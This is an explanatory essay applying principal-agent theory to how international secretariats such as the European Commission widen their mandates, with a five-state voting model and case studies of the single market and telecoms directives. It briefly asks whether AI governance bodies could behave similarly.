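# How International Secretariats Widen Their Own Mandates, and Whether AI Bodies Could Do the Same

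## How states hand tasks to international bodies and lose part of the control

An international secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organization, as distinct from its member states. Examples include the officials of the European Commission, who draft and enforce European Union law, and the officials and inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States give each secretariat a mandate, the set of tasks and powers laid out in its founding treaty or in later formal decisions. Some secretariats have come to do much more than states first intended. Scholars disagree about how often officials cause this growth against governments' wishes and how often governments want it.

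Several governments run institutes that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and there are proposals for a UN office on AI. These bodies are new or only proposed, so most of the evidence on whether they could also widen their mandates has to come from older organizations.

Much of the research uses principal-agent theory, a framework from economics and the study of American politics. It covers any relationship in which one party gives another a task and then has to worry about how it is done, as a client does with a lawyer. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), applied it to international organizations at a time when critics disagreed about what was wrong with them. Protesters at the World Trade Organization (WTO) meeting in Seattle in 1999 saw runaway bureaucracies. Other critics saw tools of the West, and American conservatives complained that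 the organizations did too little for the United States. Hawkins and colleagues argue that international organizations are like bureaucracies inside states, in that their political masters control them more or less well, and that good controls are not inherently harder to design internationally than at home.

### Why states delegate

Governments can cooperate without a standing body by adjusting their policies to one another directly. They set up an agent to do what they would do badly themselves, usually because it offers expertise, credibility or an end to laborious bargaining. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, divides this work into four jobs, using the European Union (EU) as his case.

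One task states delegate is monitoring whether they keep their promises. Each government knows what it does itself but much less about what the others do, so a common monitor that names offenders is worth funding. Another task is filling gaps in treaties. No text can spell out what each party owes in every situation that might come up over several decades, and the parties may prefer to let a court or an office settle the details as they arise. States also delegate regulation, partly because the rules are often too technical for ministers to debate line by line. In addition, governments know that each of them has reasons to go easy on firms in its own country, so they put more trust in a regulator that has no firms of its own to protect.

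The remaining task Pollack describes is deciding what the states vote on. If every state may propose new rules under majority voting, the states that lost the last vote can keep proposing alternatives that split the winners, and the bargaining never ends. Giving only one body the right to propose rules stops this, but it also gives that body influence over the result, which is one way states lose some control.

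Pollack compared these reasons with the powers granted in the EU treaties of 1957, 1986 and 1992. They matched the powers governments had given the Commission and the Court of Justice, but hardly matched those of the European Parliament, which grew because governments cared about democratic legitimacy. An international body can therefore gain authority for reasons that have little to do with efficiency or with what its own staff did.

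*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks 2014) treats delegation as a way of dealing with the difficulties of cooperation, which are greater in organizations with more members and a broader range of business. It distinguishes delegation from pooling, in which states decide together and must choose between keeping the national veto and giving it up. The two are easy to confuse, since a government may feel much the same about losing a vote as about being defied by an international official. But how far states have pooled their decisions affects how much their agents can get away with, as the example with five states below shows.

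Delegation has benefits, but states must first overcome the difficulties of agreeing on an agent. Hawkins and colleagues expect delegation to become less likely as states' preferences diverge, and when an organization's voting rules don't reflect the real distribution of power among its members.

### Principals, agents and slack

Hawkins and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that empowers an agent to act on behalf of a principal. The grant is limited in time or scope, and the principal can revoke it. In international politics, the principal is a state or a group of states acting together, and the agent is the body that receives the authority.

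To count as a principal, a party must be able both to grant authority and to take it back. The US Congress can impeach a president and remove him from office, but that power alone does not make it his principal. If Congress lets the president design environmental regulations and can later withdraw the permission, it is his principal in that field. The definition is narrow on purpose. Companies, campaigners, newspapers and outside experts all lean on international bodies, sometimes with great success, yet none of them can rewrite the body's mandate or close it down. (Some scholars would go further and regard international judges as trustees, who owe the governments less obedience than an agent does.)

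Discretion is the freedom of choice that principals deliberately leave to an agent when they set a goal but not the means. A commander who tells a lieutenant to take a hill gives him more discretion than one who orders a frontal assault at noon. More precise rules leave less discretion, as Büthe (2007) summarizes in his review of *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*.

An agent's discretion on paper can differ a good deal from its room for manoeuvre in practice, which Hawkins and colleagues call autonomy. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had a lot of discretion, since they could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But they had little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council pressed them constantly for particular results. Conversely, an agent with tight rules and careless supervisors may have more autonomy than its mandate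 suggests.

Agency slack is independent action by an agent that its principals do not want. Shirking means doing less than the principals asked, and slippage means shifting policy away from what they prefer and towards what the agent prefers. An inspectorate that visits half the sites on its list is shirking. If it visits all of them and then starts inspecting other things over the objections of the states that wrote the list, that is slippage, as is any growth in a mandate against the states' will. Pollack uses "shirking" more loosely, often for any departure from the principals' preferences.

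States have not necessarily blundered when an agent slips a little from their control. Writing a mandate and supervising staff take effort, even when the staff are perfectly loyal. Hawkins and colleagues count this effort, together with the damage from slack, as agency losses. Every act of delegation brings some of these losses, so a government that wants the benefits has to decide how much loss it will accept.

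### The controls that states have

The most obvious way for states to keep control is to write detailed rules that fix in advance which subjects the agent may handle, what instruments it may use and what procedure it must follow. Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, give most weight to whether officials may use their instruments without asking the member states first. A body with a broad mandate and many powers still has little freedom if it needs prior approval each time it uses them. The drawback of detailed rules is that states often create an agent because they cannot foresee what will come up, and an agent with no freedom cannot deal with the unforeseen.

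For reporting and monitoring, Pollack borrows a distinction from research on the US Congress between police patrols and fire alarms. A patrol is a standing committee that routinely reviews the agent's work. With a fire alarm, the principals wait until somebody complains or a court finds that the agent has broken the rules. Patrols take a lot of time and still cover only a small part of what the agent does. Fire alarms take less effort, but they depend on someone having both the knowledge and a reason to complain.

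States can influence an international body when they appoint its officials and when they decide whether to reappoint them. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* (Tsebelis and Garrett, 2001) observes that EU commissioners and judges serve renewable terms, but that the risk of losing a second term does not seem to restrain them much. Control over appointments had a much stronger effect at the WTO. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) describes how several US administrations blocked the appointment of judges to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, on the ground that it had overstepped its mandate.

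States can also cut an organization's budget. In 1993 a UN inspection report found that the World Health Organization (WHO) was not doing enough to improve local health systems. Member states froze its regular budget, and major donors reduced their funding, as Heldt and colleagues recount. Budget cuts are an imprecise way to restrain an organization that, unlike WHO in this case, does too much, because they also hurt the work that states still want.

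Principals can also control agents more subtly, by using other agents to check them. They can divide a task among several bodies with opposed interests, so that each has a reason to expose the others' mistakes, or they can hire one agent to evaluate another. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which wrote the 1993 report on the WHO, is an evaluator of this kind.

The last form of control is override, in which the principals reverse what the agent has done. In the 1990s, EU governments could overturn some Commission decisions by a qualified majority, which required roughly five-sevenths of the weighted votes. Taking powers away from the Commission required a treaty change, which every government had to agree to and every country then had to ratify. Pollack calls this the "nuclear option", very effective but hard to use.

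Most of these instruments work only if the states decide to use them, and states that disagree about what the agent should be doing will also disagree about whether to punish it. The agent can use this disagreement to protect itself. Theorists have still usually assumed that more control means less slack, but *More Control*, by Jankauskas, Bayerlein and Knill, questions that assumption.

### Gaining powers that states wanted anyway

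An agent can also gain powers without any slack. Its officials spot a problem, draft a solution, persuade governments and broker a compromise, and the states vote for it because they like it. This is entrepreneurship, and it needs no formal powers. Pollack bases his account on the political scientist John Kingdon, who held that a successful entrepreneur needs a reputation as an expert or leader, good connections or negotiating skill, and the patience to wait for the right moment. Entrepreneurship works best when governments are poorly informed or unsure of what they want. The governments that negotiated the EU's Amsterdam Treaty were well informed about the issues and about each other, and Pollack finds that the Commission, the Court and the Parliament had little influence on the outcome.

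Cortell and Peterson similarly distinguish officials who act alone from officials who persuade. They count an action as autonomous if the staff took it unilaterally, it ran counter to the intentions of the membership as a whole, and the membership could not overturn it. They call it agenda setting when the staff lobby for a change and the members then approve it.

Both routes matter to how mandates grow, but a secretariat's growth since its founding is not proof of either. Cases can be sorted by whether officials started the change, whether it went beyond what states would have done without them, and whether it lasted.

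Each of these can fail separately. Sometimes a few governments press for a new power that the secretariat welcomes but did not initiate. Sometimes officials write the first draft of a reform that the governments had already settled on, which saves the governments some work but changes little else. Officials may also take a bold step that the members reverse two years later, which shows initiative but brings no lasting gain in tasks, powers or resources.

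The middle question is by far the hardest, because nobody can observe what states would have done without the officials. Researchers can get partial evidence from what governments had proposed before the secretariat put its ideas forward, or from whether states made the same change in a neighbouring field where no officials were pressing for it. A shock such as a war or an epidemic makes the officials' influence harder to isolate, because it gives them an opening and also changes what governments want. The test is more generous than Cortell and Peterson's conditions for autonomous action in that it counts persuasion, provided the states would not have made the same change without it.

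### How far an agent can go: five states and a voting rule

A small numerical example helps show why the voting rule matters so much. It is a simpler variant of Tsebelis and Garrett's seven-government model of the EU.

In a simple model, an international body's authority is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. Five states prefer levels 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and each state likes a level less the further that level is from the one it prefers. The officials who run the body prefer 10. They move first, setting the level by how they interpret and use their existing powers. The states see the result and can replace it with any other level if enough of them agree. Since an override would hurt the officials' reputation, they pick the highest level that the states won't replace.

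Suppose all five states must agree to override the officials. If the officials set their authority at level 9, every state would rather have 8, so they all vote to lower it. If the officials set it at 8, the state that prefers 8 blocks any change. The other four want less authority but can't lower it without the fifth vote, so the officials can keep their authority at 8.

Now suppose four states are enough. At level 7, the states at 2, 4, 5 and 6 would all prefer 6, and they have the four votes needed. At level 6, the state that prefers 6 is satisfied, three states want less and one wants more, so neither side has four votes. The highest safe level is therefore 6.

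If three states can override, the states at 2, 4 and 5 will reverse any level above 5, because all three gain by returning to 5. At 5 itself, two states want less and two want more, so neither side has the three votes to change it, and 5 is the limit. In general, counting upwards from the state that wants the least authority, the officials can go as far as the level preferred by the state whose vote completes the coalition. By the same reasoning, in the seven-government version of Tsebelis and Garrett, an agent that wants more integration than anyone else can reach the position of the seventh government under unanimity, the fifth under a five-sevenths rule and the fourth under simple majority.

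Disagreement among the states protects the officials. Under unanimity, this protection depends on the single most enthusiastic state. If the state at 8 came to prefer 6, the limit would drop from 8 to 6. If all five states preferred 5, the voting rule would make no difference.

The example also assumes that states notice everything and can override without effort. Suppose that taking part in an override is as bad for each state as one point of distance on the scale. The state at 8 will then no longer bother to correct a level of 9, and the other two limits also rise by one point, so the limits become 9, 7 and 6. Real overrides can be burdensome. Tsebelis and Garrett mention the time and money it takes just to convene a conference on treaty revision.

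A state can also stop the officials without winning a vote. Suppose the state at 2 supplies something the body cannot do without, such as access to its territory or a large share of the budget, and would cut this off once the level passed 5. Under unanimity, no vote could move the officials from 8, but they could not use their authority there without the state's support, so they stop at 5. They would also stop at 5 under the other two voting rules, so the voting rule no longer matters. The state tolerates some excess over its preferred level of 2 because withholding support would also deprive it of the organization's benefits.

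UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational organization, admitted Palestine as a full member in 2011 with the support of its secretariat, Russia, and the African and Arab states. The United States could not prevent this, so it stopped paying its contribution, and UNESCO's budget shrank substantially. Heldt and colleagues report that the US government saw the admission as slippage by the secretariat. Governments can also withhold compliance. Tsebelis and Garrett point out that a government may disobey a court ruling it dislikes. The strength of such threats depends on whether anyone else can supply what the government withholds. Other members can easily replace a small contributor's dues, but they cannot grant access to a country that only its own government can open.

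So far the officials have been stretching powers they already hold. If they need new ones, the voting rule has the opposite effect, because nothing changes until the states consent. Say the body's authority now stands at 3, and the officials may make one proposal, which the states must accept or reject as it is. If all five states have to agree, the state at 2 blocks any increase, since 3 is already too much for it. If four votes are enough, the officials need the state at 4, which will accept anything closer to 4 than 3 is, so they can get just under 5. If three votes are enough, they need only the states at 5, 6 and 8. The state at 5 is the hardest of these to please, and it will accept an increase to just under 7.

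| States that must agree | Highest level officials can set under existing powers and keep | Highest level they can get approved as a new power, starting from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 8 | 3 (no change) |
| Four | 6 | just under 5 |
| Three | 5 | just under 7 |

Unanimity is thus the rule that most helps officials defend what they have already done and least helps them get permission to act. The results in the right-hand column depend on the ban on amendments. If three states could rewrite the proposal, they would settle on 5. Pollack finds the same contrast in EU law-making. When governments had to adopt a law unanimously, the Commission's right to make proposals gave it little or no influence. When a qualified majority could adopt the Commission's text but only a unanimous vote could amend it, the Commission could choose the version it liked best among those a qualified majority would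 accept.

The two columns interact over time. An organization that needs unanimity for every decision will rarely give its officials anything new to work with, so their protection may apply to very little. According to Tsebelis and Garrett, the Commission had wide freedom in carrying out European laws up to 1987, but the governments passed few laws for it to carry out.

### Authority from expertise and office

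The example assumes that the officials want a level of 10. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), think principal-agent theory is weakest at explaining what such officials want. A lawyer has interests of her own before any client hires her, but states create an international organization and write its mission statement, so it is unclear why the organization should want anything different from what they want. The usual answer is that all bureaucrats want bigger budgets and more turf. But many officials of NATO and of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organizations in the 1990s, which that view doesn't easily explain.

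Barnett and Finnemore start instead from the sociologist Max Weber's study of bureaucracy. In their account, international officials draw authority from two sources that states do not directly supply. The first is that people in modern societies tend to accept decisions from an office that follows impersonal rules, where they might resist the same decision from a person with an obvious stake in it. The second is that officials have training, experience and information that nobody else has at hand. Both sources give officials the most authority when they seem apolitical. The World Bank had far more influence over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest, which Barnett and Finnemore attribute to its concentration of experts and its reputation for neutral, technical judgement.

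Officials use this authority partly by deciding what words mean. Staff of the UN refugee agency work out in practice who counts as a refugee. UN bodies have argued that security is a matter of human rights and the environment as well as of armies, and once that view is accepted, a mandate to protect security covers far more. The mandate grows without states voting to amend it, and there may be no single act that they could override. Doctors, lawyers and economists also bring their professions' ideas of what doing the job properly involves, and they may widen their tasks because they think the mandate requires it rather than to gain bigger budgets.

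The disagreement with principal-agent theory over motives is smaller than it first appears. Hawkins and colleagues insist that their framework assumes nothing about what principals or agents want, and that it can accommodate altruists as easily as empire-builders. Cortell and Peterson accordingly use the two approaches in sequence, first using professional culture to explain what officials prefer, then the mandate and voting rules to explain whether they can get it. They add that officials on loan from their governments are less likely to develop a common outlook, and that any staff who depend on states for money and survival will feel pulled back towards what the states want.

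This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves out the possibility that officials change what governments want. If the experts in the example persuade the state at 5 that it needs a level of 6, the limit under the three-vote rule rises from 5 to 6. The states at 2 and 4 are worse off, but they have lost the third vote they need for an override. The state that changed its mind gets exactly the level it now wants, although the officials are responsible for the increase. Finding out what the states would have done without the officials then requires finding out what they would have believed without them, which is harder.

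Tsebelis and Garrett are sceptical of arguments that rely on an institution appearing neutral. Scholars of the EU find it obvious that the Commission and the Court favour integration, and governments have more reason to pay attention, so it would be odd if governments had not noticed. This is a fair point about an agency's motives, but a weaker one about its knowledge. A minister can know that an agency wants more inspections and still have no independent way to judge whether the agency is right that the present ones miss things.

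### Obedience and caution look alike

In the five-state example, when any three states can override a decision, officials who want a level of 10 will set 5, because they can work out that three states would override a 6. Officials who sincerely prefer 5 will also set 5. In both cases, the body does what the middle state wants and the states never punish it, so someone studying the record could not tell whether the officials were loyal or merely careful. The absence of sanctions doesn't show that the states are satisfied, either. If an override must be unanimous, the officials set 8, and four of the five states are unhappy but still impose no sanction.

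This makes slack hard to measure. Heldt and colleagues, who compared sixteen UN institutions, concede that they can't easily observe it directly, so they infer it from whether the states hire someone to evaluate the body, set up a committee to monitor it, cut its budget or reduce its staff. They acknowledge that states may cut a budget because of a corruption case or because their own preferences have changed, and that some slack goes unpunished. The blocked appointments at the WTO are similarly ambiguous, since the Trump administration may have wanted different things from the organization than its predecessors did.

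If the theory is right, evidence from punishments has a further problem, because officials who judge the limits well never provoke a reaction. The cases that come to light will tend to be those where officials misjudged the states or the states later changed their minds. The clearest successes, officials who drifted a long way while divisions among the states protected them, will be missing.

A better approach is to look for times when the limits on officials changed but their wishes probably did not. If a voting rule changes from unanimity to majority and the officials then pull back, they had probably been working up to the old limit. Tsebelis and Garrett read the history of the European Court this way. Its influence seemed to decline after 1987, when governments began to pass more laws by qualified majority and could therefore correct its reading of those laws more easily. Drafts that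 officials dropped and internal papers about what governments would tolerate are useful for the same reason. Public complaints from governments are weaker evidence, because a minister may denounce a decision to please voters at home and still be content to live with it.

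## The European Commission: the single market, telecoms and the AI Office

The European Commission is the executive of the European Union (EU), with one commissioner from each member state and a permanent staff of officials. Few other secretariats have comparable legal powers, so if any officials can widen their own mandate, Commission officials should be able to.

### What the Commission can do alone

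In most fields, an EU law begins as a Commission proposal. The Council, in which national ministers vote, and the European Parliament can both ask for one, but the Commission may refuse if it gives its reasons. It can also withdraw a proposal at any time before the Council has acted on it (Blom-Hansen, 2019, *Is the power of the European Commission underestimated?*). Jean-Claude Juncker's first work programme as Commission president, for 2015, announced the withdrawal of 80 proposals left over from his predecessor, and the Commission was fairly open that some of the reasons were political.

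The Commission can therefore propose or stop a law, but it needs the Council and, in most fields today, the Parliament to pass one. It has no vote on changes to the treaties.

The Commission can do some things on its own authority. It can take governments to court for breaking EU law. Where a law delegates the details to it, it can write rules that stand unless the Council or the Parliament objects, usually within two months. It can organize its departments as it likes, because the treaty leaves that to its president. Since 1957, the treaty has also let it issue certain binding directives to governments in competition policy without asking the Council.

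### The single market programme

By the 1980s, the members of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, had long since abolished tariffs on each other's goods. Other barriers to trade remained, including customs paperwork, clashing industrial standards, food rules that sheltered local producers, and public contracts that went to national firms. In 1985 the Commission, under its new president, Jacques Delors, published a White Paper with nearly three hundred measures to remove such barriers by the end of 1992. Arthur Cockfield was the commissioner responsible. Later that year the governments agreed on the Single European Act, a treaty amendment that let the Council pass most of these measures by qualified majority instead of unanimously.

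Many scholars gave Delors and his officials much of the credit for the single market. They followed Ernst Haas, who had argued in the 1950s and 1960s that cooperation in one field creates pressure for cooperation in the next, and that officials at the centre push the process along, gaining powers as they solve problems that governments share. In 1989 Wayne Sandholtz and John Zysman applied a similar argument to the single market and treated the Commission's leadership as necessary to it.

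In *A New Statecraft?* (1999), Moravcsik objects that such accounts select successful negotiations, describe the energetic officials who took part, and infer that the officials caused the success. He thinks they fail to explain why governments would need the officials' help. National governments employ millions of people, and their diplomats have decades of practice negotiating with each other. The Commission had about fifteen thousand staff, almost none of them technical specialists. An official with no vote, money or credible threats can offer only information and ideas, which are useful only if the governments are short of them. Anyone who claims that officials made the difference therefore has to explain what the governments lacked and why the officials had it.

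Moravcsik sorts the possible answers into five explanations, each with its own prediction.

| Explanation | What governments are supposed to lack | Where officials should matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Personal skill | Vision and creativity | Under the most gifted presidents, in every negotiation they take part in |
| Honest broker | A mediator they all trust | Hard fights over who gains, such as farm prices |
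| Europe's champion | Legitimacy for a European cause | Ideologically charged issues, and more so as European feeling grows |
| Technical expertise | Specialist knowledge | Complex subjects such as agriculture and monetary union |
| Network management | Coordination among their own ministries and interest groups | New subjects that cut across many ministries |

He finds most of these doubtful even before turning to the evidence. National politicians can also have the imagination to invent options and the skill to broker support that Oran Young, a theorist of international regimes, stresses in leaders. Delors may have been creative, but he was dealing with Mitterrand, Kohl and Thatcher, and calling an official skilful because his plans succeeded explains nothing. A government that hides its bottom line from other governments has the same reason to hide it from a mediator, particularly one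 known to want more integration than the governments do. National leaders appeal to European ideals as readily as commissioners do. Commission reports generally draw on meetings with experts from the national governments, so they seldom contain knowledge that those governments lack.

Moravcsik's own explanation, network management, drops the assumption that a government always knows what it wants. The firms that would gain from an agreement may be scattered across several countries and never have organized. A ministry may be so close to the industries it protects that the case for opening them never reaches the prime minister. Or the relevant knowledge may be spread over many departments, with nobody able to put it together. A small body with contacts in every country and no industries to protect can sometimes handle these problems better than a national civil service. Moravcsik expects such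 opportunities to be rare and brief, because governments can manage by themselves once the firms have organized and the ministers have noticed.

### Five negotiations compared

Moravcsik tested these explanations on five negotiations: the Treaty of Rome in the 1950s, the common agricultural policy in the 1960s, the European Monetary System of 1978–79, the Single European Act and the Maastricht Treaty of 1991. For each, he asked who first made the successful proposals, who brokered the compromises and who rallied support at home. Officials had no formal power in these negotiations, so any influence they had must have come from persuasion.

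The main plans for a common market came from German and Dutch politicians, although Jean Monnet, who had headed the Commission's forerunner, is often credited with the Treaty of Rome. Dozens of schemes were circulating in the eighteen months before the treaty talks. Monnet preferred an atomic energy agency and secretly urged national leaders to drop the common market. The German government would not accept the agency without the common market, and Monnet knew this almost from the start.

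In the 1960s the final farm rules closely resembled the Commission's drafts, which the political scientist Leon Lindberg took as a sign of its influence. Moravcsik replies that the drafts had changed to suit the governments. Sicco Mansholt, the agriculture commissioner, had wanted low support prices and openness to imports but got high prices and protection. In 1965 the Commission's president, Walter Hallstein, tried to tie a farm agreement to central financing. France boycotted Community business for six months. Governments then accepted an informal national veto on matters of vital interest, and Hallstein lost his post.

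Helmut Schmidt and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing negotiated the European Monetary System largely in secret, through personal representatives. Schmidt once said that the Commission could not run a local bus system. Roy Jenkins, the Commission's president during the negotiations, estimated that he had contributed less than a quarter of the Franco-German proposals, and Moravcsik considers even that generous. The only idea distinctive to Jenkins, large transfers from richer to poorer countries, was never in serious contention.

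Delors played a more prominent part in the Maastricht Treaty, because he chaired the committee of central bankers whose report became the blueprint for monetary union. Yet the committee members Moravcsik interviewed, including Delors, could not recall a significant proposal that he had made or vetoed. Most of the report's provisions came from a plan written twenty years earlier. In the treaty talks, Germany got its way on nearly every monetary question where Delors opposed it. He also helped organize a Dutch draft for an entirely new treaty, but the governments voted almost unanimously not to discuss it. Moravcsik credits him with some influence only on secondary matters, such as financing for poorer members.

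The Single European Act is the exception. It was the only one of the five cases in which governments had not debated detailed proposals before or alongside those of the officials, though Britain had suggested a package of market reforms that did not catch on. Little in the White Paper was new. One official recalled that Cockfield found most of its contents in the desk drawers of Commission staff, and the Commission had been running a programme against technical barriers since 1969. Cockfield and his colleagues combined these measures into a single package. National ministries saw nothing in common between customs forms, plant-health checks, sales taxes and the deregulation of services, and no minister had both the knowledge and the incentive to combine them.

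Officials and members of the European Parliament also helped build a constituency for the reform. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, encouraged multinational firms to form the European Roundtable of Industrialists, while a group of British, Dutch and German parliamentarians organized business support for removing trade barriers. But the Roundtable discouraged the Commission from pursuing the plan just after the White Paper appeared, and became an influential supporter only once the governments had agreed.

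Even in this case, officials did not decide who would gain. Before taking office, Delors toured the capitals and found broad support for the internal market but none for monetary integration, stronger institutions or a common defence policy, all of which he preferred. The national leaders struck the main bargains themselves and kept the European Parliament out of the negotiations.

On the three-part test, officials did start much of the single market programme, and its results lasted. It is less clear whether the programme went beyond what governments would have done without them. Governments were already removing trade barriers where the Commission was not in charge, including through Franco-German accords, the Schengen agreement on border checks and world trade talks, which suggests that some liberalization would have come anyway. Moravcsik himself estimates that a programme this broad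 would probably not have emerged as quickly or as thoroughly without the officials. This counts as entrepreneurship, but it involved no slack, because every government signed the treaty.

As in the five-state example, the new voting rule also made it easier to approve new measures and to correct officials who overreached.

### Was the officials' help really redundant?

Moravcsik is right to look for proposals that governments had already made, because these are a good sign that governments did not need officials to think of them. In the working paper that preceded the article, Moravcsik (1998) counts some of his own earlier work among the studies that generalized from a single case.

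His conclusion that the other four negotiations ran efficiently without help is less secure. It rests partly on the observation that neither participants nor later commentators could identify a better deal that the governments had missed. But people rarely notice that a deal was missed if nobody thought of it. By his own account, national leaders in the early 1980s did not know what a single market package could offer them until officials assembled it. If the officials had not done so, the negotiations of those years might have looked just as efficient.

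Blom-Hansen draws on the idea of a focal point, a solution that people settle on because it stands out from equally acceptable alternatives. A body that drafts proposals can make one option stand out, even if it invented none of them. Some scholars believe the European Court of Justice did this in 1979, when it held in *Cassis de Dijon* that a product lawfully sold in one member state should generally be admissible in the others. Moravcsik disagrees. He thinks this kind of mutual recognition was the only workable route left after two decades of failed attempts to write common standards, and that the ruling sped up the Commission's action by a few years at most.

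Sandholtz and Alec Stone Sweet make a broader objection to studies of treaty bargains. They argue that firms that trade across borders want common rules, European institutions supply them, and the new rules encourage more trade and more demands. By the time governments negotiate a treaty amendment, years of this process have already changed what they want. If so, Moravcsik's method would miss much of the officials' influence, because he takes governments' preferences as given and compares what officials and governments proposed in a negotiation. But general economic change could also have changed those preferences, and it is hard to isolate the officials' contribution.

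Pollack's position is closer to Moravcsik's than the quarrel between their schools suggests. Hodson's *The Little Engine that Wouldn't* summarizes Pollack as arguing that the Commission can succeed only when governments are unsure what they want, little is at stake in how they divide the gains, and important groups outside government support it. Pollack and Moravcsik both make success depend on circumstances, and think these were unusually good in the mid-1980s.

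A study by Simon Hix, which Blom-Hansen reports, helps explain why. Under Delors, the government whose vote decided the outcome in the Council wanted a policy far from the existing one, so it would accept a wide range of proposals over no change. By the late 1990s that range had narrowed and new laws had become much harder to pass, so Delors's successors, who may also have been less able, had much less room to act.

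Moravcsik acknowledges that it is uncertain how far his finding applies outside Europe. If the best-equipped secretariat in the world rarely sways a treaty negotiation, a weaker one should do so even less often. But European governments are also unusually capable, know each other well and have bargained together for decades. Governments in an organization with nearly two hundred members, many with small civil services, may rely more on its officials.

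Moravcsik's finding also concerns treaty changes, which presidents and prime ministers watch closely. He accepts that officials have real autonomy in the Community's daily business, where decisions are smaller and much more numerous. Some of the Commission's most contested uses of authority were part of this daily business.

### Telecoms: directives without the Council

In the late 1980s every member state still ran telecommunications wholly or partly as a state monopoly, according to the European Commission's *Commission Directive 88/301/EEC* (1988). The monopolies often covered the telephones, modems and other equipment that customers connected to the network. The directive required governments to end exclusive rights over this equipment and let other suppliers enter the market.

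The Commission adopted the directive without a Council vote, relying on Article 90 of the treaty that founded the European Economic Community. The article barred governments from treating public or privileged companies in ways that broke the treaty's other rules. Its third paragraph required the Commission to ensure that governments complied and to address directives or decisions to them where necessary. Although the Commission could have pursued offending governments individually, it read the paragraph as allowing a general directive that abolished the same kind of monopoly in all the member states at once.

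France took the Commission to court, arguing that general rules of this kind were legislation and therefore a matter for the Council. Italy, Belgium, Germany and Greece supported France in *Case C-202/88 French Republic v. Commission of the European Communities*. Together they were five of the twelve member states, including three of the four largest.

In March 1991 the European Court of Justice (1991) confirmed that the Commission could use such directives to specify, in general terms, the obligations that governments already had under the treaty. It upheld the core of the directive, which ended exclusive rights to import, sell and connect equipment. But it struck down the parts on "special" rights, because the Commission had not explained which rights it meant. It also struck down a requirement that customers be able to end long-term contracts, because Article 90 applied to the actions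 of states, not to what companies did on their own initiative.

By then the Commission had used the same paragraph again. Its *Commission Directive of 28 June 1990* (1990) opened up telecommunications services, and Spain, Belgium and Italy challenged it with much the same result. The Commission later extended the directive through further directives of its own, including two in 1996.

The result of the test is more mixed here than it was for the single market. Officials clearly started the change, and it lasted. Governments rewrote the treaties several times afterwards without taking the power away, although doing so would have needed unanimity. But the Commission probably didn't go far beyond what governments wanted when it opened the equipment market. They had largely accepted the programme in an earlier Commission policy paper, and the suits challenged the legal route rather than the aim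 of liberalization.

Acting alone still mattered, because ministers could have amended the same reform, delayed it or attached conditions if it had gone through the Council. Five governments had gone to court to deny the Commission the power to lay down general rules, but the court confirmed that power. This is slippage over who decides, even though most of the principals could accept the policy.

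Howarth and Roos (2017), in *Pushing the boundaries*, call such conduct activism. They apply the term when an institution works unusually hard to carry out an expansive reading of its existing powers, or tries to enlarge them. They treat entrepreneurship as one form of activism, marked by features such as new policy ideas. They observe that much of the Commission's activism has come from treaty provisions that nobody had applied before. Activism can fail, as Hallstein's did in 1965. He lacked what the Commission had in 1988, a text it could point to and a court willing to accept most of its reading.

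### Has the Commission lost its drive?

Many scholars believe the Commission has been in decline since the 1990s. In their view, governments kept integrating after the Maastricht Treaty but gave the new work to their own summits or to separate bodies such as the European Central Bank and the EU's diplomatic service. Hodson looked for evidence in the years from 2007 to 2011, when a banking crisis and then a debt crisis forced the EU to remake much of its economic policy. These crises should have been an opportunity for an ambitious secretariat.

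He found few cases in which the Commission tried to use it. Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, called for stronger financial supervision six days after credit markets seized up in August 2007. José Manuel Barroso, then president of the Commission, made no substantial public comment on regulation until the following January, when he warned against futile attempts to hold back financial globalization. The Commission later proposed a good deal of financial regulation, but most of it gave the Commission little new authority. The new European Systemic Risk Board, for example, could only make recommendations, which national authorities could decline to follow if they gave reasons.

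Governments kept control of most of the rescue money. In May 2010 they approved a €60 billion fund that the Commission had proposed and would help to run, but they also created a €440 billion fund under their own control. The Commission promised a proposal for a permanent mechanism, but by December the governments had settled on an intergovernmental one and agreed to wind up the €60 billion fund. For the EU budget after 2013, the Commission asked for a 6.5% cut in total payments, while the European Parliament wanted more spending. Hodson counts only one proposal as a clear bid for more central power, the September 2011 plan for a financial transaction tax that would have given the EU part of the revenue.

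Some of this restraint was probably tactical. France and Germany disagreed about joint borrowing through Eurobonds, so the Commission published a discussion paper and went no further. Commissioners who hope for a second term also need their governments' support.

To distinguish caution from a lack of ambition, Hodson looks for issues on which the Commission had allies and still held back. Sarkozy wanted tighter financial regulation, international support for a joint fiscal stimulus was growing, and the Parliament wanted a bigger budget. Barroso was slow to support any of them. Hodson argues that Barroso led a centre-right Commission that cared more about balanced budgets and light regulation than about gaining powers. The pace of financial legislation fits this explanation. Charlie McCreevy, who had defended hedge funds, produced roughly one proposal every four months as the commissioner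 responsible, while his successor, Michel Barnier, produced almost one a month. The worsening crisis could account for part of that increase, and the explanation does not fit well with a centre-right Commission's support for a new tax. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume, as in the five-state example, that officials always want more authority.

The study covers one Commission over five years. Soon afterwards, when the EU built its banking union, the Commission was active again, but according to Howarth and Roos it promoted the transfer of eurozone bank supervision to the European Central Bank, not to itself.

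Blom-Hansen thinks that scholars underestimate the Commission when they measure its decline by its formal position. He accepts that its control over the agenda has weakened, because the Council and the Parliament can now negotiate changes to a proposal directly with each other, but he focuses mostly on what it can still do informally. It meets national officials in about 700 expert groups and another 200 to 300 committees on the implementation of EU law, where it can try out ideas before it commits itself. It can also build alliances, as its environment department did in the late 1980s with campaigners, scientists, journalists and sympathetic national officials. That coalition helped turn EU biotechnology policy from business-friendly to restrictive.

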